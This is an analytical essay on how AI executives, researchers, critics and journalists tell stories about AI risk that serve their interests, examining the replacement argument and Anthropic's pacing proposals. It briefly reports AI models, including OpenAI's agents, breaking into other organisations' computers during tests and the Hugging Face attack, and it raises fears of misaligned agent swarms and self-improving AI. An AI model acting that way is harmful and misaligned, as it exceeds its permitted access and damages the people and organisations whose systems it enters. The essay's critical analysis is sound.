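# Self-justifying and self-aggrandising narratives in the AI industry and the debate on AI risk

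## Who tells stories about AI risk, and what they stand to gain

Many of the people who speak publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a stake in it. Some build AI or sell the chips it runs on, and others study it, regulate it, report on it or campaign against it. They disagree about how dangerous it is, and their answers often suit their own interests.

Even executives who sell AI technology disagree about how dangerous it is. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, argued that the US government should have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier in the largest initial public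 offering in history, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. That September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had put the chance that the world will end in 2030 at "0%" and called it irresponsible to scare people. Demand for AI chips had by then made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, at $5.3 trillion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. These executives cannot all be right about the danger, but they could all be sincere, and each has something to gain if the public believes them.

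### What the argument is about

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. In ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga divides the AI scenarios into those in which an AI improves itself until it controls people and those in which a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to do enormous damage. Veiga writes that "no one knows" how reasonable such fears are.

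People feared AI before anyone had an AI product to sell. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. AI has been tied to fundraising for nearly as long. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other computer scientists introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to present a research programme and ask for money for it, as Rehak (2025) recounts in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*.

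Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions differ widely. Veiga's covers AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, means systems that compete with humanity's best at almost anything. Rehak points out that the milestones have also moved, from beating the world chess champion to writing text, and suspects that business motives help keep the term in use. Because the term is so loose, executives can disagree about how close AGI is without any of them being wrong about what a particular machine can do.

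Present harms are the damage that AI already does. The Future of Life Institute lists discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration, effects on workers, weapons and environmental damage among them in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). People often call these harms "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to both labels because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. The labels can also make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted and flatter people who call themselves "long-term".

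### From 2015 to the letters of 2023 and the warnings of 2026

In January 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. That December Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI to develop AI for humanity's benefit, without needing to make a financial return. DoNews' *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese trade column, reports that by late 2025 the company's documents had lost the key words about safety and freedom from profit. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared misuse. Two open letters followed in 2023. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models, including Claude Mythos 5, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left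 Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. That month Amodei called for slower progress in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Altman and Musk agreed with him, and President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax". At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the 2023 letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The letter gave both present harms and existential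 risk as reasons, listing propaganda and lost jobs alongside "loss of control of our civilization".

More than 30,000 people signed, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Fortune (2023) also found heads of AI companies among the early names: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Their signatures are hard to interpret because the Future of Life Institute said the pause applied to "a very small pool of actors". The head of a smaller company would therefore give up little by signing and might hope to gain ground on the leaders. The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may well be true, and it would mean rivals had less to gain from signing.

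Nobody paused in response to the letter. Altman said it missed "most technical nuance", Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Researchers who work on present harms, including Timnit Gebru, attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers, although its notes cite a paper on the harms of language models that Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The institute responded to the complaint that it was feeding hype by saying that AGI may be possible and sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

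The second text is a single sentence, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risk. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whom it describes as the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders from Meta did not sign. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to make such worries easier to voice and to "open up discussion".

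Altman had not signed the pause letter, but he did sign this statement. It required nothing of anyone, which helps explain why rival chief executives signed the same document. For the same reason, their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up. The statement did get attention from governments. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Within days, some commentators suspected a bid for publicity or for regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

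### When a story serves its teller

A narrative is an account of what AI is, where it is going and who should act, and it includes some facts and leaves out others. The term is not a criticism, since nobody can talk about the future of AI without a narrative. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, saw the attack as a set of "engineering problems to be solved", like those aircraft makers have worked through one by one, as NDTV Profit reported in *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). People who fear a loss of control see the attack as an early instance of it. Ng's account leaves out the possibility of a failure so large that nobody gets to repair it and try again, while the alarmed account tends to leave out that people had disabled some of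 the safeguards beforehand.

A self-justifying narrative implies that the teller is right to do what they already do. When CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him on safety, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of its products and that existing laws on liability and unauthorised entry are sufficient. If he is right, Nvidia should go on selling chips and Congress can leave the law alone. The argument could be sound, but it has a gap, because a company loses value only from the harms that customers or courts trace back to it.

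A self-aggrandising narrative makes the teller's work, role or insight seem more important than the evidence shows. The Center for AI Safety announced that its coalition of signatories was "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that many eminent people hold a belief but cannot establish the risk itself, so the Center presented a successful appeal as something closer to a finding. Critics make a similar charge against the companies. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses Silicon Valley of cultivating a myth of men whose special genius makes their inventions dangerous, and suggests that they now believe it.

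Neither kind of story has to be a lie, which is a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Some people did lie on the pause letter, by adding the names of others who had never signed. Hype exaggerates what a technology does or will soon do, but it can be honest. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to end spam within two years. Hype often justifies or glorifies the person who spreads it, though it need not. Other claims are both true and convenient. For example, OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and every organisation that raises money to study such behaviour can use that fact.

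### The tellers and their gains

Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, can benefit from talk of existential risk in several ways. According to Bristow and colleagues, it makes the technology look powerful and jobs at the company sound important, gets the company included when officials write the rules, and leads investors to expect large returns. Ng, speaking in October 2026, named publicity, investment and the chance to block free rival models. Both lists come from reasoning about incentives, not from measuring what a company gained from a warning. The table below likewise lists gains that someone telling each story could make, whether or not anyone pursues them.

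| Teller | Common narrative | Possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | AI is dangerous and needs careful developers and public rules | Investment, recruits, rules that rivals struggle to meet, a good conscience |
| Chip makers | The danger is exaggerated and existing law is enough | Chip sales, fewer export limits, no slowdown |
| Open-model companies, which let anyone download their models | Large rivals stoke fear to stop free competition | Freedom to publish, users, a name as defenders of openness |
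| Investors | AI will transform the economy, so early money will pay | A higher price for what they own, lighter rules |
| Politicians | A slowdown helps China; or the public needs protection from AI companies | Votes, industry support, data centres in their districts |
| Safety researchers | The risk is real and too few people work on it | Grants, influence, status, a sense of urgent purpose |
| Critics | Companies exaggerate, and the real damage is already here | Readers, donations, a reputation for seeing through hype |
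| Journalists and their outlets | Insiders are frightened; or insiders are selling something | Audience, subscriptions, an air of seriousness |

Views on regulation closely match these interests. In September 2026 the large Western developers favoured outside governance, while supporters of open models were far less keen, as Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. The interests also conflict directly over chip exports. Amodei's November essay backed three bills to tighten export controls on chips such as Nvidia's, while Huang wants chip companies to be free to sell abroad. Huang told viewers to "read between the lines" of the calls for regulation. According to BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims*, he thinks the people making them want relief from laws that already bind them.

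People outside the companies also stand to gain, though usually less. The Future of Life Institute had an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI risk weekly, thanked readers for their attention in *AI #196* in November 2026 and was grateful to have become "trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. Jones accuses technology executives of criti-hype, criticism that inflates the power of the thing criticised, in an article on a campaign site that asks visitors to donate. The news outlet Zeteo ran two opposing essays on whether AI could kill everyone, one of them Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and placed an invitation to subscribe above the text. Such an outlet benefits from the debate whichever side wins. Bristow and colleagues add that pessimism helps a journalist's credibility,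 because audiences tend to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive.

A good conscience is the hardest of these gains to observe. Someone who has spent ten years building AI, or ten years opposing it, has strong reasons to want those years to have been well spent. People can engage in motivated reasoning, sincerely reaching the conclusion that suits their interests or self-image, without being paid or planning to do so.

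### Four questions that the debate runs together

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Four questions about his claim need separate answers:

1. Is it true?
2. Does he believe it?
3. Does he, or his employer, benefit from it?
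4. What does it do to public debate?

A warning can be sincere, correct or good for the speaker's company in almost any combination. Hubinger could be sincere but wrong, or he could be right while his employer's investors take the warning as a sign of a powerful product. The word "still" in Serazio's (2026) title, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, allows for a warning that is correct and also helps sell the product.

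Other writers and executives answer one question and assume, without argument, that this settles another. Huang thinks the warnings are false and concludes that the people who give them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (the remark that gives Hong (2026) its title), but people often believe false things in good faith. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) infers what insiders mean from how they benefit, claiming that those who warn of extinction "mean that their own work is maximally important". The warnings may well give investors that impression, but the insiders may mean only what they say. DoNews tries to settle whether the danger is real by pointing to the debate itself, arguing that a danger which debate can solve was never a doomsday. But nuclear war can be a real danger even if negotiation can prevent it.

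The same mistake occurs on the alarmed side. Prospect complains that audiences believed Coxon and Hubinger on the assumption that people who make the technology must know best. Their jobs give them knowledge of the systems, and Coxon's resignation is some evidence of sincerity, but neither fact establishes a probability of extinction. Prospect goes too far, though, in treating the framing, rather than the numbers, as the real issue. A 10 per cent chance of everyone dying would matter a great deal under any framing, so somebody has to ask where the number came from.

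When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god." The exchange did little to help viewers judge whether the figure was sound. Bristow and colleagues worry that academics and campaigners without company backing can also advance corporate interests unintentionally when they talk about existential risk, even if the risk is real.

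## The case for building a technology one calls dangerous

Hubinger works for one of the companies that build the technology he fears. Engineers who gave a bridge a 10 per cent chance of collapse would normally refuse to open it, so his position needs a defence. The usual one is the replacement argument, the claim that if a careful developer does not build a dangerous technology, a less careful one will. It is a self-justifying narrative in the plainest sense, because a developer who accepts it may carry on building. It could also be correct. Spelled out, it has four premises:

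1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not this developer takes part.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it and how.
3. This developer is more careful than the rest.
4. Its entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit of its care.

If all four hold, the developer makes the world safer by building than by staying out. But if nobody else would build the technology, staying out might prevent the danger. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a careful builder would lose control of it just as a careless one would. A developer is also badly placed to judge how its care compares with its rivals', or how much its entry makes them speed up.

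Even a sound version of the argument shows only that joining the race is better than staying out. That is less than the companies need, because the remaining risk could still be unacceptable, and a developer might do more good by campaigning for everyone to stop.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Altman made an early version of this argument in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought that, if it was going to be developed anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit, but its commitment to forgo profit did not last.

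Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he recalled that he and his colleagues did not feel the leadership "was taking these things seriously", so they left to "do this on our own". He wanted a careful alternative to OpenAI, as Altman had wanted one to Google. If Amodei was right, the founders of OpenAI either overestimated their own care from the start or could no longer rely on it within about five years. Both attempts to be more careful than an existing company also added a competitor, and Musk later added another with xAI.

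Amodei described the years since he left as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. Such a comparison might show which company behaves better, but the replacement argument depends on what the race would have looked like if Anthropic had never joined it, which the comparison cannot show.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company exists mainly because safety research needs "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. It argues that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

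This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but a weaker reason to found another company that trains them, since researchers could do some of the work on a rival's models. Anthropic answered that somebody also has to put the results into real systems quickly, and that this requires an organisation that builds them.

Anthropic wrote that safety research must not end up speeding the release of dangerous technology. As an example of its own restraint, it said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research, releasing it only after the public state of the art had come closer. Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, a set of published reading notes, that the company discussed neither the incentives of its founders, funders and employees nor the effect of its actions on other laboratories. Anthropic did admit that its work on AI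 might bias it towards expecting rapid progress, but Matuschak worried that money and position could lead a company to accelerate however good its forecasts were.

The restraint of 2022 did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. Outsiders can hardly check what the leaders told people in private. The change still matters, because a company adds much more to the race by overtaking its leading competitors than by staying behind them.

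In January 2026 Amodei made a much stronger version of the claim that somebody will build the technology anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. If one company held back, he argued, others would build it "nearly as fast", and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on.

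His reasons are that the recipe is simple, needing little more than data and computing power, and that the rewards are enormous. Those are good reasons to expect that someone would eventually build powerful AI, but much weaker reasons to expect that they would build it just as soon. The same essay proposes holding authoritarian states back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. If that would work, governments can slow AI down by restricting the supply of computing power, and the pace is partly a matter of choice.

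The argument also holds only if disaster is possible but avoidable, since a careful developer would otherwise be either unnecessary or unable to help. Amodei holds that AI systems which pursue the wrong goals are a real risk but neither inevitable nor, on theoretical grounds, even probable. In November he rejected the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, and that he asserts it more than he argues for it.

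### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how finely balanced the case can be. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a new developer. The developer's safety work removes 2 percentage points, and the competition it adds puts 3 back:

10 − 2 + 3 = 11 per cent.

A developer can do useful safety work and still make the world more dangerous by adding to the competition. Entering the field lowers the overall risk only if the safety work reduces it by more than the extra competition increases it.

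Now suppose the developer believes that its safety work removes 3 points and that its competition adds only 2. It enters with a clear conscience, expecting the risk to fall to 9 per cent, when in fact the risk rises to 11. It has misjudged each number by one point, and nobody can measure either that precisely. The developer makes both estimates itself, and its founders, investors and staff all have reason to prefer the answer that lets them continue. The developer will not discover the error through experience either, because a world with an 11 per cent risk will most likely look the same, year after year, as one with a 9 per cent risk.

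The error also grows with the number of developers who make it. If three developers make the same mistake and their effects simply add up, the risk rises from 10 to 13 per cent, while they believe they have together lowered it to 7.

If several companies each think they are the most careful, at most one is right. The others might still do good, since even the second most careful company could take the place of the worst. But this assumes that a newcomer replaces an existing company. Google stayed in the field when OpenAI entered it, and OpenAI stayed when Anthropic entered. When a newcomer displaces nobody, most of its benefit has to come from changing how the others behave.

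Amodei later relied on this kind of influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he claims that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to match them. He denies that the term means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice.

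This is a plausible way for one company to change others, though the evidence for it is the recollection of the person who has the most to gain from it. thezvi suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they know Anthropic likes to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

Amodei himself raises the bigger difficulty. A leading company has more influence on the rest, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He answers that Anthropic's record, including the revenue and the lead it has given up, validates the strategy overall. That record can show that the company has made sacrifices, but it can hardly show how much Anthropic sped up its rivals. thezvi objects that Anthropic is running towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as better safety, and that its rivals follow it in both.

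### Cal Newport's dilemma

In June 2026 Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It was "not inevitable", the company wrote, but might come before most institutions were ready. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, compared this to the Ford Motor Company announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about it as long as less cautious car makers existed. Newport, a computer scientist, calls such publicity "doom trolling" and gives the companies two possibilities:

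- If they truly believe that their products might cause widespread harm, the only moral response is to stop at once and do everything they can to stop the others.
- If they do not really believe that such harm is likely, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders.

The replacement argument is an answer to the demand that AI companies stop. Ford can prevent the fires by withdrawing its trucks, but a company that fears an uncontrollable AI can't remove the danger by stopping its own work, because a rival could still build one. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It backed a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). If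 the four premises are true, a company can believe its own warnings and still have good reason to keep building.

Newport does not examine those premises, so his dilemma is only as strong as the case against them. But the second part of his demand, that a frightened company should try to stop every other laboratory, holds even if the premises are true. If competition forces everyone to take risks, an agreement would remove the cause, while adding another competitor would not. According to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, companies that wanted to stop would lose employees to rivals and face lawsuits from investors, so choices that are rational for each company could together lead to catastrophe. A company that sees its position this way should be working hard to get everyone out of it. Anthropic's June proposal was thin by that measure. It offered arms-control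 treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model, with few details, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

Some people who share Anthropic's fears agree with Newport that the company should stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever their rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and wrote against it. As thezvi summarises his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would like a global pause but does not expect one, and thinks that without it a good outcome depends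 largely on companies that take safety seriously. He argues that if those companies stop and their worried employees resign, the campaign for a pause may gain, but the people left at the frontier will care less about safety. thezvi answers that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, and that resigning in public obviously works.

There is some evidence for that last claim. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that safety concerns reached the mainstream with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon got a worldwide hearing by leaving, which an ordinary replacement would not get by starting work. This weakens the replacement argument when employees also use it to justify staying, on the grounds that a less careful person would take the job.

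How much one company would achieve by stopping is partly a question of fact, and Anthropic's success has changed the answer. Amodei's "nearly as fast" already allows for some delay. In October 2026 he estimated that Anthropic's models had been several months ahead before the company held one back. If the leading company stops, the frontier does not advance until the next one catches up, and Alberto thinks only Anthropic and OpenAI are really in contention. A small laboratory can fairly claim that its absence would change nothing, but the claim is much less convincing from one of two leaders. Alexander could reply that a few months' delay is not worth losing a careful company.

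Newport's two possibilities also overlap. The first covers people who believe their products "might" cause widespread harm, and the second covers people who do not think it "likely". Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but improbable fits both, and by his own account Amodei holds this view. People can sincerely warn of a disaster they think is unlikely, but Newport's reasoning would make Amodei a cynic for doing so.

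Another possibility is motivated reasoning, in which a founder believes both the warnings and the replacement argument, but came to believe the argument because it allowed the work to continue. Such a founder would be sincere, but would not judge the numbers in the worked example reliably. Outsiders cannot determine whether Anthropic's founders reasoned this way, but they can compare the company's promises with what it did.

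### A withdrawn pledge and a call to slow down

In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. The promise became part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It mattered to the replacement argument because it gave outsiders something firmer to rely on than the company's favourable view of itself.

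In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's failings, which includes this change, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

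The new policy follows from the replacement argument. If a pause by one company only passes the lead to another, promising to pause alone is a mistake. But the argument also weakens its own premise that Anthropic makes a difference by being more careful than its rivals, because it gives Anthropic a reason to be less careful when they come close. A company could follow this reasoning step by step until it behaved like everyone else, and at each step it could truthfully say that stopping alone would not help.

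Amodei answered Calvin with his own list, which includes Anthropic's support for SB 53 (a Californian law that makes AI companies disclose their safety practices), strict filters against biological misuse, a clash with the US Department of War, and the delayed release of Mythos. thezvi accepts that these involved large sacrifices, but suspects that circumstances left the company little choice in several cases. They are evidence that Anthropic takes more care than a company concerned only with profit would. But they do not replace the lost pledge, because Anthropic chose each of them at the time and could have chosen otherwise. That leaves Amodei's assurance in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but, as thezvi points out, he does not explain how he would find that out.

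Seven months after the company dropped the pledge, its chief executive called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees. Such a letter lets worried staff press for a slower pace without resigning.

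Amodei was not asking for a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
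3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, but without them rivals could not trust its promise to slow down. Only the other two steps would limit the speed of the race, and both depend on people outside Anthropic.

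In January Amodei had called substantial slowing untenable, but his January and September essays are closer than they look. In January he already hoped for "slight moderation", and in September he still did not want a halt. He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, and so could not have used the extra time well. This reason is scientifically respectable and fits Anthropic's old view that safety research needs advanced models. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because it justifies all the years the company spent catching up and supports restraint once the company has reached the front.

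The response was mixed. Alberto notes that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The global step had little chance without the two governments. The evaluators did arrive, and in October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to thezvi, however, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

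In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced some restraint that did not depend on rivals. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that he wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Anthropic also delayed its next model, whose training is now due to start in January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, that more than 100 others are due to follow, and that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

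Häggström finds the waiting period absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of models separate the present from a loss of control, waiting 14 days for each would gain humanity 84 days. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows when it had planned to begin training. The company had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was putting the work off by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the postponement is probably real. It is harder to judge how much the company gave up by waiting, since it released new versions of its two top models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

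The November measures are small, but they change the replacement argument. A 14-day wait would be pointless if any restraint by one company merely handed the lead to its rivals, so Amodei evidently thinks that Anthropic can accept some delay on its own. He and Häggström now disagree about how much. Amodei accepts two weeks without a matching promise from OpenAI, but not two months. As in the worked example, Anthropic is again the one weighing the safety gained from a delay against the influence it would lose by giving up its lead. In January, the company will also decide for itself whether its safeguards have improved enough for training to begin.

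## Claims that AI companies' work is the most important in history

The heads of the leading AI companies have long said that their technology will change the world. In 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and more profound than electricity or fire, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai*. He was still making the comparison five years later (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*). In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster".

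These remarks are about the technology, but they also flatter the people who build it, and it is easy to confuse the importance of AI with the importance of its builders. AI could be more important than fire even if any one company's contribution is small. Amodei argued in January 2026 that if one company didn't build AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If so, no company can take much credit for AI's existence. A company could still claim credit for making AI safer or spreading its benefits, but it would need separate evidence for that.

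### How the claim is built

Three essays by chief executives make the case at length: Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (2024) and "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). None of them contains the following argument in so bare a form, but its parts recur in all three:

1. The goal is AGI or superintelligence, which will transform almost everything.
2. It could arrive within a few years.
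3. The few organisations that build it will have a large say in how it turns out.
4. The benefits will be so great that they outweigh what the work costs now.

Someone who accepts that AI companies' work is the most important in history has good reason to give them money, electricity and patience. The companies' argument becomes self-aggrandising where they claim more than they can support.

These claims often leave the goal undefined. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that humanity is close to "digital superintelligence" without explaining how anyone would recognise it. He adds that ChatGPT is in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" because hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day. The number of users measures reach, and by that standard a popular search engine would also be more powerful than any human.

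In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered hype, and he prefers "powerful AI". He describes systems that would outdo Nobel laureates in most fields, work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". People could argue about borderline cases, but the description is specific enough that a company could clearly fail to meet it.

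The deadlines vary just as much. In 2024 Altman thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would have meant 2030, and nine thousand 2049. In his 2025 essay he gave closer dates, saying that systems that "figure out novel insights" were likely in 2026 and useful robots possible in 2027. But a novel insight could be anything from a minor lemma to a new theory of physics, so even a small result could count as meeting the prediction. Altman opens the same essay by announcing that "the takeoff has started", which removes the deadline. He concedes further down that people using AI to speed up AI research is only a "larval version" of a system that improves itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement caused a heated argument online, and that new research suggested he might be right. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take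 much longer.

The executives are more modest about their own role than their critics often allow. Altman describes the whole industry, "not just OpenAI", as building "a brain for the world", and he wants society to decide the broad limits on its use. But he also wants alignment solved before superintelligence becomes cheap and widely available. That order favours the builders, because the companies would hold the technology until then.

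Amodei writes in his essay that he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and that it is dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms. According to ITPro, he also wanted to avoid looking like a propagandist. Yet he ends by predicting that many people will be "literally moved to tears" and calls the future he hopes for "a thing of transcendent beauty", in which he and his readers might play "some small role". The New Republic later urged readers to see through the "religious bromides" of both Amodei and Altman. That is a fair description of the essay's ending, but it doesn't address the long argument before it.

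Most of that argument concerns biology. Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, has driven more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold, because the same few people often make several such discoveries, and because some discoveries could have come years sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because cells and patients take time to respond no matter how intelligent the experimenter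 is.

Amodei's argument is much better than a comparison with fire because readers can see where it might go wrong. Successful scientists may make repeated discoveries partly because success brings them money, equipment and good students, which AI would not multiply so easily. Amodei calls his numbers guesses.

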